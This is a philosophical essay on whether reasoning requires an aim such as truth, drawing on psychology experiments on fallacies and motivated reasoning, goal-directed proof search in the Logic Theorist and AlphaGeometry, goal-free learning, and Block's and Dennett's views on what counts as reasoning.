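This is a mistake, because the hand could contain an ace, a queen and a king but no ten. The ace and the queen would make the first premise true, and the king would make the second true. This holds even if "or else" means that only one of the pairs can be present, since the second pair isn't there without a ten.

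On the erotetic theory, a reader who makes this mistake represents the first premise as two alternatives, an ace and a queen or a king and a ten. She includes only what the premise mentions, so the first alternative leaves open whether there is a king. Having both alternatives in mind raises the question of which is the case. She then reads that there is a king and takes this to answer the question as fully as it can. Only the second alternative mentions a king, so she drops the first. That leaves a king and a ten, and she concludes that there is a ten.

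In each of four problems like this one, between 90 and 94 per cent of 120 participants drew the fallacious conclusion. Only 13 or 14 per cent of the same 120 people drew an invalid conclusion from control problems, such as one with the premises that there is an ace and a king, or else a queen and a jack, and that there isn't an ace. In an earlier experiment by Walsh and Johnson-Laird, around 80 per cent of participants accepted a similar fallacy in sentences about Jane kneeling by the fire and Mark standing at the window.

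Walsh and Johnson-Laird explain the mistake without mentioning questions. They think people match the second premise to whichever alternatives mention the same thing. To decide between the two explanations, Mascarenhas and Koralus gave another 120 people the premises in reverse order. They argue that matching should work equally well in either order, whereas the erotetic theory predicts fewer mistakes when the king comes first, because nothing can be an answer until there is a question. The rate of mistakes did fall, which supports the erotetic theory, but the drop was small and left the rate between 81 and 84 per cent. Mascarenhas and Koralus tentatively suggest that the people who still made the mistake went back and took the premises in the other order.

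They also found the fallacy with "some". If some thermotogum has a property, and Maritima is a thermotogum, it doesn't follow that Maritima has the property. About 40 per cent of 977 participants thought it did, apparently because "some thermotogum" raises the question of which one, and "Maritima" sounds like the answer.

Koralus and Mascarenhas hold that people find an unanswered question uncomfortable, partly because they have to keep several possibilities in mind, and that they therefore accept an answer too readily. Peirce similarly described doubt as an uneasy state that people struggle to escape. But the theory also explains how people can reason well by asking more questions. If the reader had asked whether the hand with the ace and the queen might also contain a king, she would have had another alternative in mind. The second premise would have matched that alternative too, and she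 would have had no reason to conclude that there is a ten.

These results don't show that the participants were aiming at an answer instead of the truth. The experimenters asked what followed, and most participants presumably wanted to get it right. Koralus and Mascarenhas describe what the capacity for reasoning does, and the aim they give it is closer to what this report calls a function. A person can aim at truth while using a capacity that works by searching for quick answers, just as she can aim at an accurate measurement while using a ruler that is too short.

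### Supposing what is false

People often reason from things they don't believe. Ann might suppose that Jane had a beer, work out that there would be no beer left and that Jeremy would be upset, and conclude that if Jane had a beer, Jeremy will be upset. She can do this even if she is sure that Jane drank ginger ale. A mathematician who wants to prove that there is no largest whole number supposes that there is one, adds 1 to it and gets a larger number, which contradicts her supposition. She is hoping for this contradiction, so she doesn't seem to be aiming at truth when she takes the step that leads to it.

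McHugh and Way reply that a supposition is a different attitude from a belief, and that a person doesn't get anything wrong just by supposing something false. Whether her next steps are right depends on what would be the case if the supposition were true. If only one beer was left and Ann supposes that Jane had it, Ann would be right to suppose next that there are none left and wrong to suppose that there are some. Eventually she stops supposing and forms a belief, either that one thing would follow from another or that the supposition is false, and she does want this belief to be true.

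This works well for the episode as a whole but less well for single steps, especially the mathematician's, because no possible situation contains a largest whole number. McHugh and Way allow for this by saying that a situation can be just a set of claims, even if those claims can't all be true together. But something has to determine which claims belong to the set, and the natural answer is that it contains whatever follows from the supposition. In that case, we need the rules of good inference to say what the mathematician is aiming at in each step, whereas McHugh and Way wanted the aim to explain the rules. They admit that they don't have a full account of supposition.

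A question-centred account has less trouble with this case. The mathematician is asking whether there is a largest whole number, and she takes each step to help answer that question. A step can do this even if she believes neither its premises nor its conclusion.

### Wanting a particular conclusion

A father whose son is accused of theft may badly want to believe that the boy is innocent. As Hieronymi's account predicts, he can't believe it simply because he wants to, but he can recall the boy's good deeds, find fault with the witness, and stop thinking about the question as soon as he feels reassured.

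In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people who want to reach a certain conclusion still try to be rational and to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They accept the conclusion only if they can find enough evidence for it, but their wish affects which memories they draw on and how they weigh evidence.

It is hard to say what the father is aiming at. Truth is still the standard for his reasoning, since he will have made a mistake if the boy is guilty. It also limits what he can conclude, because a confession would probably change his mind. But his wish for a particular answer explains much more of his thinking, including why he questions the witness and why he stops when he does. McHugh and Way say their account allows for systematic error as long as people aren't aware of it. The father would probably be troubled to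 notice that he had examined only the evidence against his son, which suggests that he does care about getting it right.

So the father seems to aim at truth while also having a goal that conflicts with that aim. If he didn't aim at truth at all, he wouldn't need to build a case. But the weaker this aim is compared with his wish, the less it explains about how he reasons, and McHugh and Way partly relied on an aim to explain why reasoning proceeds as it does. The aim of settling a question doesn't explain how he reasons either, because a guilty verdict would have settled the question just as well, and he might have reached it sooner.

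### What reasoning evolved to do

Mercier and Sperber's theory that human reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments with other people would explain the father's evening. Someone defending a position in an argument does well to look for points in its favour and leave the other side to look for points against it. A bias towards supporting points could therefore be useful in a debate, even though it makes a person thinking alone unreliable.

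This is a claim about an evolved function, not a constitutive aim, and the two can differ. Eating evolved to nourish the body, but a diner may order a pudding purely for the taste. Likewise, a woman working out alone whether she can afford a house may be using a capacity that evolved for persuading others, though she has no wish to persuade anyone.

McHugh and Way distinguish what reasoning is from how people tend to reason and how their brains do it. They think Mercier and Sperber's evidence, which consists partly of systematic errors, bears mainly on how people tend to reason. This seems right, but it also means that McHugh and Way can't cite the usefulness of true beliefs to our ancestors as evidence that truth is the constitutive aim of reasoning.

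Arguing with others raises another problem for the truth aim, one that doesn't depend on evolution. Suppose a student in a debating competition has to defend a ban on cars, though she opposes it. She spends an hour working out the best arguments for the ban, and her view doesn't change. She has surely been reasoning, but not to form a true belief about whether to ban cars. McHugh and Way could say that she wanted true beliefs about something else, such as which arguments would hold up against objections. That is plausible, and it shows that we can't tell what a reasoner is trying to get right just from the conclusion she argues for.

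### The case against a truth aim

All these replies assume that a person can aim at truth when drawing a conclusion. Matthew Vermaire argues in *Judgment's aimless heart* (published online in 2024 and in *Noûs* in 2025) that nobody rationally does so.

His first premise, which is about aims in general, is that someone who rationally does one thing with the aim of achieving another does it at least partly because she sees it as a means. A woman at an auction raises her hand because she thinks this will place a bid. She may also know that raising it burns calories, and she may want to burn more of them, but that isn't her aim because it isn't why she raises her hand. The thought that one thing is a means to another can be unconscious, and it can be weaker than a belief.

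His second premise is that people don't draw conclusions because they see believing them as a means to believing the truth. For example, Vermaire asks his friend Winifred to bring gin to a dinner party. She remembers that it is Sunday and that local shops don't sell liquor on Sundays, so she infers that she can't buy gin today. Her premises are about the day and the shops, not about her beliefs. Nor could she have started from the thought that believing she can't buy gin would be a way of believing the truth, because she would then already have accepted the conclusion she was about to infer.

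Perhaps Winifred had this thought in the background just before she drew her conclusion. But then she must have arrived at the thought somehow. If she was aiming at truth when she did, she needed an earlier thought of the same kind, and so on without end. Her general trust in modus ponens doesn't help, because she would still have to get from that to the view that this particular belief would be true. At some point she must take a step towards her conclusion without aiming at truth.

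The regress that threatened Ann's intention to believe what is true would arise whatever she intended, but Vermaire's problem arises only for truth and aims that depend on it, such as knowledge. Someone who doesn't believe in an afterlife could learn that believers are happier, or that a billionaire pays people to believe. She would then see the belief as a means to happiness or money. But she couldn't see it as a means to believing the truth without coming to believe in an afterlife.

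McHugh and Way, like Horst, would reject the first premise, since they think a disposition or a power can give a person an aim without any thought about means. Vermaire answers that he is disposed to become drowsy when he inhales chloroform, and might become more sensitive to it over time, but drowsiness isn't his aim. This disposition, like the thigh bone's, responds to very little, whereas almost anything could change Winifred's mind. A woman crossing an icy road is trying to stay upright, though she has no view about the many small corrections her body makes.

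Vermaire could agree that she is trying to stay upright, but say that this is her aim in crossing the road, not in each movement of her ankles. He says much the same about reasoning. In his view, we aim at truth in inquiry and in deliberate thinking about a question. Winifred has this aim when she asks herself whether she can get gin, tries to remember the opening hours and checks that it is Sunday. She can see each of these as a way to find out the truth without yet knowing what it is. A pupil who cross-multiplies to solve an equation can likewise say why she is doing it before she knows the answer.

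Vermaire finds it hard to imagine an inference in which the person isn't focusing on a question or directing her attention to anything. The man on the bus comes close to being such a case. If Vermaire is right, the final step in his thinking was no more and no less aimed at truth than Winifred's, and the only difference is that an inquiry led up to hers.

This argument doesn't apply to the aim of settling a question, at least if any answer will do. Winifred can see in advance that believing she can buy gin would settle the matter just as well as believing she can't. So even if she has this aim, it can't explain why she draws one conclusion rather than the other, which depends on what she knows about Sundays.

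## What does a goal add to the search for a solution?

What Winifred knows about Sundays implies that she can't buy gin today. It also implies that she can't buy gin today or 17 is even, because "A or B" follows from A. *Deductive reasoning* (2010), a survey of the psychology of deduction, lists this rule among those that psychologists have taken from formal logic. Since B can be anything, even one belief has infinitely many consequences, and nearly all of them are useless.

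*In Defense of Clutter* (2022) explains that Harman uses his advice against cluttering one's mind with such trivialities to reject the view that a person ought to believe everything that follows from her beliefs. Winifred can use the advice to decide what to leave out, but she knows where to begin because she has a question about gin. So even if no single inference needs an aim, a search through many inferences may go much better with a target, meaning a particular conclusion chosen in advance.

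### Forward and backward reasoning

Forward reasoning derives consequences from what is given, whatever they may turn out to be. Backward reasoning starts from the desired conclusion and looks for premises that would yield it. Suppose that a program stores one fact, that it rained last night, and seven rules:

1. If it rained, the streets are wet.
2. If it rained, the washing on the line is wet.
3. If it rained, the water butt is full.
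4. If the streets are wet, the bus is slow.
5. If the washing is wet, Luke has no clean shirt.
6. If the water butt is full, the tomatoes will survive the week.
7. If the bus is slow, Ann will be late for work.

Someone asks whether Ann will be late. Reasoning forward, the program applies rules 1, 2 and 3, then applies rules 4, 5 and 6 to the results, and finally applies rule 7. That takes seven steps, counting each use of a rule as one step. Reasoning backward, the program starts with the conclusion that Ann will be late. Rule 7 gives that conclusion if the bus is slow, rule 4 gives a slow bus if the streets are wet, and rule 1 gives wet streets if it rained, which it did. That takes three steps.

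Both searches end with the same argument, from the rain to the wet streets, the slow bus and Ann's lateness. The question is not a premise of the argument and does not make it stronger. The forward search would have taken the same seven steps if nobody had asked anything, because the program could only have used the question to decide when to stop, and the answer happened to come last.

Backward reasoning can also take more steps than forward reasoning. Suppose the program has eight more rules. Ann will be late if she oversleeps, if she can't find her keys or if her mother rings. She oversleeps if her alarm fails or if she went to bed late. She can't find her keys if Luke has moved them or if she left them at work. Her mother rings if it is Ann's birthday. The program has no facts about any of this. A backward search that happens to try all eight rules before it gets to the bus takes eleven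 steps. The forward search still takes seven, because none of the program's facts trigger the new rules. In general, forward reasoning takes many steps when a lot follows from the facts, and backward reasoning does when the conclusion could have come about in many ways.

A target also makes it possible to search from both ends. Suppose that ten roads lead out of every town and a traveller wants to reach a town six roads away. If she works outwards from home, she may have to consider more than 1.1 million routes (10 + 100 + 1,000 and so on, up to a million). If she works three roads outwards from home and three roads back from her destination, and looks for a town that appears on both lists, she considers only 2,220. This method requires her to know which town she wants. If any town with a beach will do, she can recognise one when she arrives, but she has no particular town to work back from.

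### The Logic Theorist and the British Museum

In *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1957) estimated how much a target reduces the search for a proof in logic. Their program, the Logic Theorist, searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's work on the foundations of mathematics. They compared it with what they called the British Museum algorithm, a name that recalls the joke that monkeys typing for long enough would produce every book in the museum.

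The British Museum algorithm starts from the axioms, applies every rule to them in every possible way, and then does the same to the results. It checks whether each new line is the theorem it has to prove. If a theorem has a proof, the algorithm will eventually find it. But Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that the first thousand theorems it generated would include only six of the sixty or so in the chapter they were using. A computer of the time would have needed hundreds of thousands of years to generate them all.

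The Logic Theorist mostly works backward. To prove B, it looks for a known theorem of the form "if A then B" and then tries to prove A. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the chapter, about half of them in less than a minute each. It also saves time by trying only known theorems that resemble the one it has to prove. This shortcut also requires a goal, because the program has to compare the known theorems with the one it is trying to prove.

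The Logic Theorist is faster than the British Museum algorithm, but it can miss a proof that exists. The British Museum algorithm would in principle have proved the 14 theorems on which the Logic Theorist failed. The target was therefore not necessary for deriving theorems from the axioms, but it reduced the time needed from far longer than a human lifetime to a minute.

### Proofs that came before their problems

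AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, includes a language model trained on computer-generated problems. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe generating nearly a billion random sets of premises, such as a triangle with a few extra points. A deduction engine, which applies fixed geometrical rules and some algebra, derived everything it could from each set. They chose one of the derived facts as a conclusion only after this step, then traced it back to the premises it depended on. This gave them a problem and a proof that the engine had derived before the problem was chosen.

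Sometimes the proof used points that weren't needed to state the problem. In one example, the proof that line HA is perpendicular to line BC uses two other points, D and E. Geometers call these auxiliary points, and thinking of them is often the hardest part of an olympiad problem. The language model learned from such examples to suggest them.

The procedure produced more than 100 million different theorems. Some were already well known, and one had a proof of 247 steps. The engine derived all of them by the same rules, and no step depended on which fact would later become the conclusion. None of the 30 olympiad problems on which Trinh and colleagues tested the program was among these theorems. Deriving whatever follows from random premises rarely produces the particular theorem somebody wants, even though it produces an enormous number of theorems.

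It also produces many trivial conclusions. *GenesisGeo* (2025) describes a later system that makes its training problems in the same order and uses a filter to keep only the non-trivial conclusions. The system then checks each proof backward and removes auxiliary points that the proof doesn't need. The engine doesn't distinguish trivial theorems from interesting ones, so the researchers have to build that distinction into the filter.

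### Solving the problem on the exam paper

When AlphaGeometry is given a problem, the engine again derives everything it can from the premises, but this time it stops if it reaches the conclusion. Otherwise, the language model suggests an auxiliary point, and the engine starts deriving again. *AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the engine can't add the point itself, because deduction doesn't introduce new geometric objects. For example, the engine can't prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles until the language model adds the midpoint of the third side.

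The engine alone solved 14 of the 30 test problems. It solved 18 with human-written rules for adding points and 25 with the language model. The language model receives both the premises and the conclusion before it suggests a point. A natural inference is that it steers the proof toward the conclusion, while the engine deduces without a target.

Duan, Liang and colleagues give a reason to doubt this in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025). They added auxiliary points at random, ran a deduction engine after each attempt, and solved 25 of the same 30 problems. (They credit AlphaGeometry with only 24, because they found a mistake in one of its proofs.) They then favored points in striking positions, such as a midpoint that happens to lie on a circle, and solved 28. Whether a point is in a striking position depends on the diagram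 and not on the statement to be proved.

They also collected 409 harder problems. Their engine solved 204 of them with random points and 263 with points in striking positions, while AlphaGeometry solved 177. The comparison isn't clean, because their engine is about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and can handle two names for the same point. A test of what knowing the conclusion contributes would have to hide it from AlphaGeometry's language model and leave everything else the same. The experiment does show that a program can solve olympiad problems when it uses the conclusion only to recognise when it has been proved. But with random points, their engine solved only two of the 65 hardest problems, the same number as AlphaGeometry.

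Some of AlphaGeometry's successors make more use of the target. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) work from both ends by giving the language model a list of what follows from the premises and a list of what else would follow if the conclusion were true. AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of 50 problems from the olympiads of 2000 to 2024. Its engine alone solved 16, and the average gold medallist would solve about 41. AlphaGeometry2 also had larger language models and about 300 million training theorems, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the second list.

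Seed-Geometry, which *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes, solved 43 of the 50. It also solved the geometry problem from the 2025 olympiad in two seconds, once people had translated the problem into its language. InternGeometry reached 44 in December 2025. Its language model proposes intermediate claims as well as auxiliary points, and an engine checks them, sometimes in more than two hundred exchanges on one problem. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, found that the system did significantly worse when it could add points but not propose claims.

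An intermediate claim is a smaller target on the way to the main one, so this is fairly direct evidence that targets help. InternGeometry also needed only about 13,000 training examples. Zhao and colleagues started from a general language model that had already learned a good deal of mathematics, which makes that number less impressive, but it still suggests that choosing good sub-goals can replace some brute force.

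### Rules that wait for a question

People can't derive everything that follows from what they know, so they must select what to derive. In *The psychology of proof*, the psychologist Lance Rips suggests that the mind has some rules that run forward unprompted and others that run only backward from a goal. In his model, a person who has p and "if p then q" in mind automatically infers q, and likewise infers A from "A and B". These forward rules can safely run without a goal because each conclusion is already part of a premise, so they soon run out of things to derive.

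The rule that infers "A or B" from A could be applied forever, so the model uses it only backward, when "A or B" is already the goal, by searching for A or for B. The rule that joins A and B into "A and B" is also restricted to backward use, since it could otherwise go on to produce "A and B and A" and so on. To test whether an argument is valid, the model first runs its forward rules until they produce nothing new. If they haven't produced the conclusion, it runs its backward rules.

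Suppose that Jane either came to the party and brought beer, or came to the party and brought gin. It follows that she came and that she brought beer or gin. The Open Logic Project's *Constructing proofs*, a chapter of a logic textbook, uses an argument of this form to show that one can work forward from a premise or backward from a conclusion. In the case where Jane brought beer, the forward rules soon yield "she brought beer", and the next line of the proof is "she brought beer or gin". The line "she brought beer or an elephant" would follow just as validly, but the prover writes "beer or gin" because that is part of the conclusion to be proved.

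This model would explain why the people in Handley's experiment apparently drew conclusions by modus ponens that their task gave them no reason to draw. It would also explain why nobody who hears that it is raining concludes that it is raining or it is Tuesday. But Johnson-Laird has argued that people avoid conclusions that are less informative than their premises, and "it is raining or it is Tuesday" is less informative than "it is raining". If he is right, people could avoid such conclusions without having any rule that applies only when they have a goal.

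### Experts and novices

A car starts from rest and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for 5 seconds. How far does it go? A novice will probably start from the distance she has to find. To find that, she needs the average speed, which in turn requires the final speed. The final speed is 2 times 5, or 10 metres per second, so the average is 5 metres per second and the distance is 25 metres. An expert is more likely to start from the given acceleration and time and work out the final speed, then the average speed, then the distance. Both use the same three equations, but the expert doesn't have to stop and work out which quantity she needs next.

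*Models of competence in solving physics problems* (Larkin, McDermott and colleagues, 1980) describes two computer models of this difference. The model of the less competent solver picks an equation that contains the quantity it needs and treats any other unknown in it as a new goal. The model of the more competent solver applies whichever principles it can to the quantities it already has. Together the models accounted well for the order in which people applied principles to problems about motion and forces.

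Experts who work forward may still be using a target, since they have read the question and have seen hundreds like it. *Expertise in Problem Solving* reports that novices go by a problem's surface features, whereas experts respond to its deep structure, and that novices tend not to know when to use what they know about physics. An expert who recognises a type of problem may know at once which quantity to calculate first, because she knows what such problems usually ask for. Her experience with earlier targets then guides her choice of steps, as a backward search does for the novice. Textbook problems also help her by including little irrelevant information, and working forward would look less skilled if a problem listed thirty irrelevant measurements.

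Beginners don't always work backward either. Trafton and Reiser cite earlier studies in which people learning to program in LISP tended to reason forward, from the input toward the required output. The direction seems to depend on the subject as well as the person's skill.

### Find every angle you can

In a triangle ABC, the angle at A is 50 degrees and the angle at B is 60 degrees. The side BC continues past C to a point D. In a conventional problem, a pupil has to find the angle ACD. If she works backward, she notices that this angle and the angle ACB lie on a straight line, so she needs ACB. She finds that it is 70 degrees, remembers that she needed it to find ACD, and subtracts it from 180 to get 110. In a goal-free problem with the same diagram, she has to find every angle she can. She finds ACB because she already knows the other two angles of the triangle, and then ACD because she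 now knows ACB.

The Australian psychologist John Sweller and his colleagues found in the 1980s that students often learned more from problems without a set target. In 1983, Sweller, Mawer and Ward reported that students who practised on such problems switched sooner to working forward, as experts do. A year earlier, Sweller and Levine had reported that people tracing a maze learned less about its pattern if they knew where the exit was. Sweller's explanation is that working backward from a target takes up attention. A student has to keep in mind the target, what she has so far, the gap between the two and any sub-goals, which leaves her little attention for noticing which rule suits which situation.

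These experiments are about learning, and a pupil with a target may solve a problem well but learn less from it. So they don't contradict what happened with the Logic Theorist, whose makers wanted proofs. But they show that a target can use up resources as well as save them, at least in a mind that can hold only a few things at once.

Sweller told the teacher Ollie Lovell in 2017 that goal-free problems work really well, but only in a very limited number of areas, which was one reason his group moved on to worked examples. The teacher Greg Ashman explains this limit in *The Goal-Free Effect*. Pupils must have something to explore, but the problem must be so constrained that they will probably reach the unstated goal just by finding what they can. Simple geometry problems meet both conditions. When Ashman tried a goal-free problem using a mathematical model of the depth of water in a tidal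 harbour, his pupils didn't find what he had intended.

His description of the goal as "unstated" is apt. The pupil has no target, but her teacher does and has drawn the diagram so that almost any path leads to it. A small diagram can therefore limit the number of useless steps, as a target does in a larger search.

### Does a stopping test amount to a goal?

The British Museum algorithm checks each new line against the theorem it has to prove and stops when they match. So even exhaustive search may have a goal, and perhaps no program has ever solved a problem without one.

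We can test how much the check contributes by changing the theorem. The Logic Theorist would then look for different premises from the start. The British Museum algorithm would produce the same lines in the same order but stop at a different place. The check sets a standard of success, as an aim does, and explains why the search ends, but it doesn't explain any of the steps before that.

A test that ends a search isn't enough to give the search a goal, though some people will think it is. A woman who has lost her keys might go through her pockets from left to right, just as she would for a receipt, and stop when she finds them. She is obviously looking for her keys, even though they don't affect the order in which she looks, because she would also skip a pocket she remembered emptying, try the car next, and give up if her husband rang to say he had them. Without these other responses, she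 would be more like a coin sorter, which has a function but isn't trying to find the right slot. In the sorter, a coin rolls past a row of slots, each wider than the last, and drops through the first one it fits. Each slot tests the coin, and the rolling stops when the coin passes.

A person can also do the check instead of the program. Suppose the program only prints theorems, and a logician reads the printout until she finds the one she wants. She has a goal, but the program no longer contains anything that looks like one, and it makes exactly the same deductions as before. If it did have a goal when the comparison was part of its code, that goal made no difference to any of its deductions. It is better to say that the check gave the program the function of finding that theorem. Whether such a program reasons at all is a separate question.

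A long enough printout contains a proof of every provable theorem in the chapter, but it doesn't show which line the logician needs, so something has to recognise that line, whether it's the logician or a line of code. For AlphaGeometry's training problems, the conclusion was chosen after all the deducing was done, so there was nothing to recognise during the deduction. This works for making exercises, but it doesn't help someone who arrives with a problem of her own.

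"Find every angle you can" is different because it gives the pupil an aim. It sets a standard by which a wrong angle is a mistake and an overlooked angle is a shortcoming. The aim also explains why she keeps going after finding the 70-degree angle, and why she goes back if the angles of her triangle add up to 190 degrees. She has an aim but no target, so the goal-free effect can't show that people reason without an aim, or that they reason better without one. Hieronymi could even say that the pupil has a question about each angle as she comes to it.

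The deduction engine also finds everything it can, and one could describe it as following the same instruction. But it stops when its rules yield nothing new, and it would do so even if a programmer had accidentally left out half of them. A pupil who realised she had forgotten about angles on a straight line would go over the diagram again. The man on the bus had no instruction, not even to find what he could, and he would have had no reason to mind overlooking the factors of 391.

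## Does a system that finds right answers without aiming at them reason?

AlphaGeometry's deduction engine derives its conclusions without aiming to answer a particular question. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that gives sensible answers without deriving anything.

Block's machine can carry on a typed conversation for up to an hour. A large team of programmers has already listed every conversation of that length in which one side's replies all make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It always has a sensible reply, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

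Nobody could build Block's machine. He supposes that there are a thousand trillion meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. The number of conversations is then a 1 followed by 1,500 zeros, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. But his argument that intelligence is more than the capacity to respond sensibly only requires the machine to be logically possible. Smaller tables are easy to build. A table of every product of two whole numbers below 1,000 has a million entries and fits on a phone, and anyone who looks up 17 times 23 in it will find 391.

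Three other systems seem to reach right answers without aiming at them. A pocket calculator gets to 391 by doubling and adding. The British Museum algorithm lists whatever follows from its axioms until a line matches the theorem somebody wants. Natural selection produces solutions that nobody was looking for. If an antibiotic reaches a dish of several billion bacteria, a few may carry a mutation that lets them pump it out. The others die, and the survivors soon multiply to fill the dish.

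If a researcher adds the drug because she wants resistant bacteria, the process in the dish solves her problem. One could object that without her there is no problem to solve, since a problem needs a description of what would count as a solution. But the process in the dish is the same in both cases.

### The same results without an aim

McHugh and Way hold that something counts as reasoning only if the aim of getting things right regulates it. On their view, none of the four systems reasons, though each produces something a reasoner could have produced.

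Natural selection is the best example for the view that reasoning requires a goal. Bacteria in a dish can evolve resistance to a drug, so if finding solutions were enough for reasoning, the dish would contain some reasoning. Hardly anyone would accept that, and an obvious explanation is that nothing in the dish is trying to work out how to resist the drug.

But the dish lacks premises as well as an aim. The mutation can arise whether or not the drug is there, so the pump doesn't follow from anything about the drug the way "the streets are wet" follows from "it rained". Someone who thinks reasoning needs premises but no aim can exclude natural selection just as easily.

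The aim view also groups the calculator with the table of products as things that don't reason, although only the calculator works out its answers. McHugh and Way can admit that this is a big difference, but they can't say that it makes the calculator a reasoner.

### Doing the sum and looking it up

Block's explanation of what is wrong with his machine doesn't mention an aim. He thinks whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. In one of his examples, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and repeats each one's moves against the other. His moves are as good as theirs, but they are no evidence that he is clever once we know where they come from.

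On the processing view, structured steps that respect logical relations are enough for reasoning. This is roughly how Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe a bare inferential transition. The view explains the difference between the calculator and the table. A mathematician could turn the calculator's steps into a proof that 17 times 23 is 391. The table's entries don't depend on one another, so a misprint could change 391 to 397 without affecting any other entry, and the lookup would work just as before.

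The difference may not show up in behaviour. A calculator that accepts numbers of up to eight digits can receive only about ten thousand trillion pairs of them, and a big enough table could store what it displays for each pair. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami argues against Block that the conversation machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than the nature of its processes, shows its lack of intelligence. He may be right about conversation. For example, a list that the programmers finished last year contains nothing about this week's news, although Block replies that an intelligent Robinson Crusoe wouldn't know the news either. The argument seems harder to apply to multiplication, because the table and the calculator would always display the same number.

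Block rules out only certain kinds of processing and doesn't require a thinker to work the way people do. He would still call Martians intelligent if they behaved as we do but processed information differently. So on his view, it doesn't matter that the calculator and the pupil multiply in different ways.

It is less clear that the calculator has any thoughts to reason with. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's rules connect thoughts, and a calculator's voltages probably aren't thoughts, even though each stands for a digit. The British Museum algorithm is a better candidate for reasoning because it stores sentences of logic and applies its rules to them according to their form, but it doesn't believe its axioms. On the processing view, both systems reason only if the steps can connect things that merely represent numbers or claims.

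Block himself might exclude the calculator. He says his conversation machine lacks a "richness" of processing, which perhaps involves applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, though he admits he can't say much more about it. A calculator may lack this richness too, since it has a few fixed methods and learns nothing.

### Treating a thing as if it had goals

You can use a little physics to predict what will happen to a pot left on a burner. To predict what an alarm clock will do, you need to know what it is for, but not how it works. Neither method helps much against a chess computer. The best way to predict its moves is to assume that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. On that assumption, you can expect it not to take your knight if it knows that doing so would lose it a rook.

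In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a way of predicting behavior that he calls the intentional stance. We treat a thing as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. Dennett claims that having beliefs and goals is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way.

Dennett faces the objection that, on his view, anything would have beliefs and desires. A lectern stays where it is, just as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there. Dennett excludes the lectern because this description tells us nothing we didn't already know. The same seems true of saying that the calculator wants the right answer. Anyone who knows that it multiplies can already predict that it will display 391, and if the chip is faulty, the description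 would lead us to expect, wrongly, that the calculator will try again.

A thermostat's behavior is easy to explain without goals. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett considers one that keeps a room close to 68 degrees. Its switch closes when the temperature falls to 66 and opens when it rises to 70, and this rule explains everything the thermostat does. The British Museum algorithm is similar, since its rules fix the order of its lines and the theorem only determines where it stops. A chess computer, by contrast, attacks in one position, defends in another and gives up a piece in a third, and the only short description that covers all these moves is that they help it to win. So on Dennett's view, nearly all flexible problem solvers have goals.

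Natural selection is a borderline case. We could predict that bacteria will become resistant to an antibiotic by imagining a designer who wants them to survive. But this method gives the wrong prediction when an improvement requires foresight. A designer would put up with a worse drug-expelling pump for a few generations if this led to a much better one, whereas natural selection generally weeds out the worse pump.

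Block's conversation machine is the most awkward case for Dennett. The best way to predict its replies on any subject is to ask what Aunt Bertha believes and wants, so by Dennett's criterion the machine seems to have beliefs and goals. Dennett could reply that a system's internal complexity tends to grow very rapidly as it handles more situations, so anything that really behaves this flexibly must rely on compact general principles rather than a list. This is probably true of anything that exists, but it doesn't answer Block's question of whether the right behaviour would be enough even if it came from a list.

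Whether a system has goals may depend on the observer. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. A chess computer might then have goals relative to its opponent but not relative to its programmer. Ten years later he emphasised that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, which treats a system as having beliefs and goals, but that how well the stance predicts behaviour is an objective fact.

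Daniel Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything we do from physics alone. A woman's husband phones to say he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to buy some wine. A human listener can predict that a car with two people and a bottle in it will arrive within the hour. A Martian could predict this too, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. A Martian who didn't see that the husband would have found another way home if the road had been closed would be missing something real about the husband's behaviour.

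### Caring whether one is right

For the philosophers John Haugeland and Brian Cantwell Smith, the crucial question is whether anything matters to a chess computer, which Dennett doesn't ask. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) explains that Haugeland thought understanding depends on "giving a damn", which includes being able to take responsibility. Smith argued in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that a system must be able to distinguish right from wrong and care about the difference. As Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, he thought this was necessary even for taking an object to be an object. He wrote that most computer systems represent the world in ways that matter to us and not to them.

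Smith distinguished two kinds of intelligence: reckoning, the kind of calculation that computers excel at, and judgment, dispassionate deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. By these definitions the calculator and the British Museum algorithm reckon, and Smith never denied that reckoning can be extremely powerful. But *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) quotes a passage in which he refused to treat reason as something without commitment, so he would probably not have said that these systems reason.

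*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023) objects that Smith's conception of judgment is highly idealised. It is too demanding as an account of reasoning in general. A pupil who multiplies 17 by 23 so that she can go out to play shows no ethical commitment, but she is still reasoning. Smith could agree, because he describes judgment as the standard to which human thinking should aspire, and thinking that falls short of it could still be reasoning. This leaves open whether a thinker must care about being right, which is a more basic demand.

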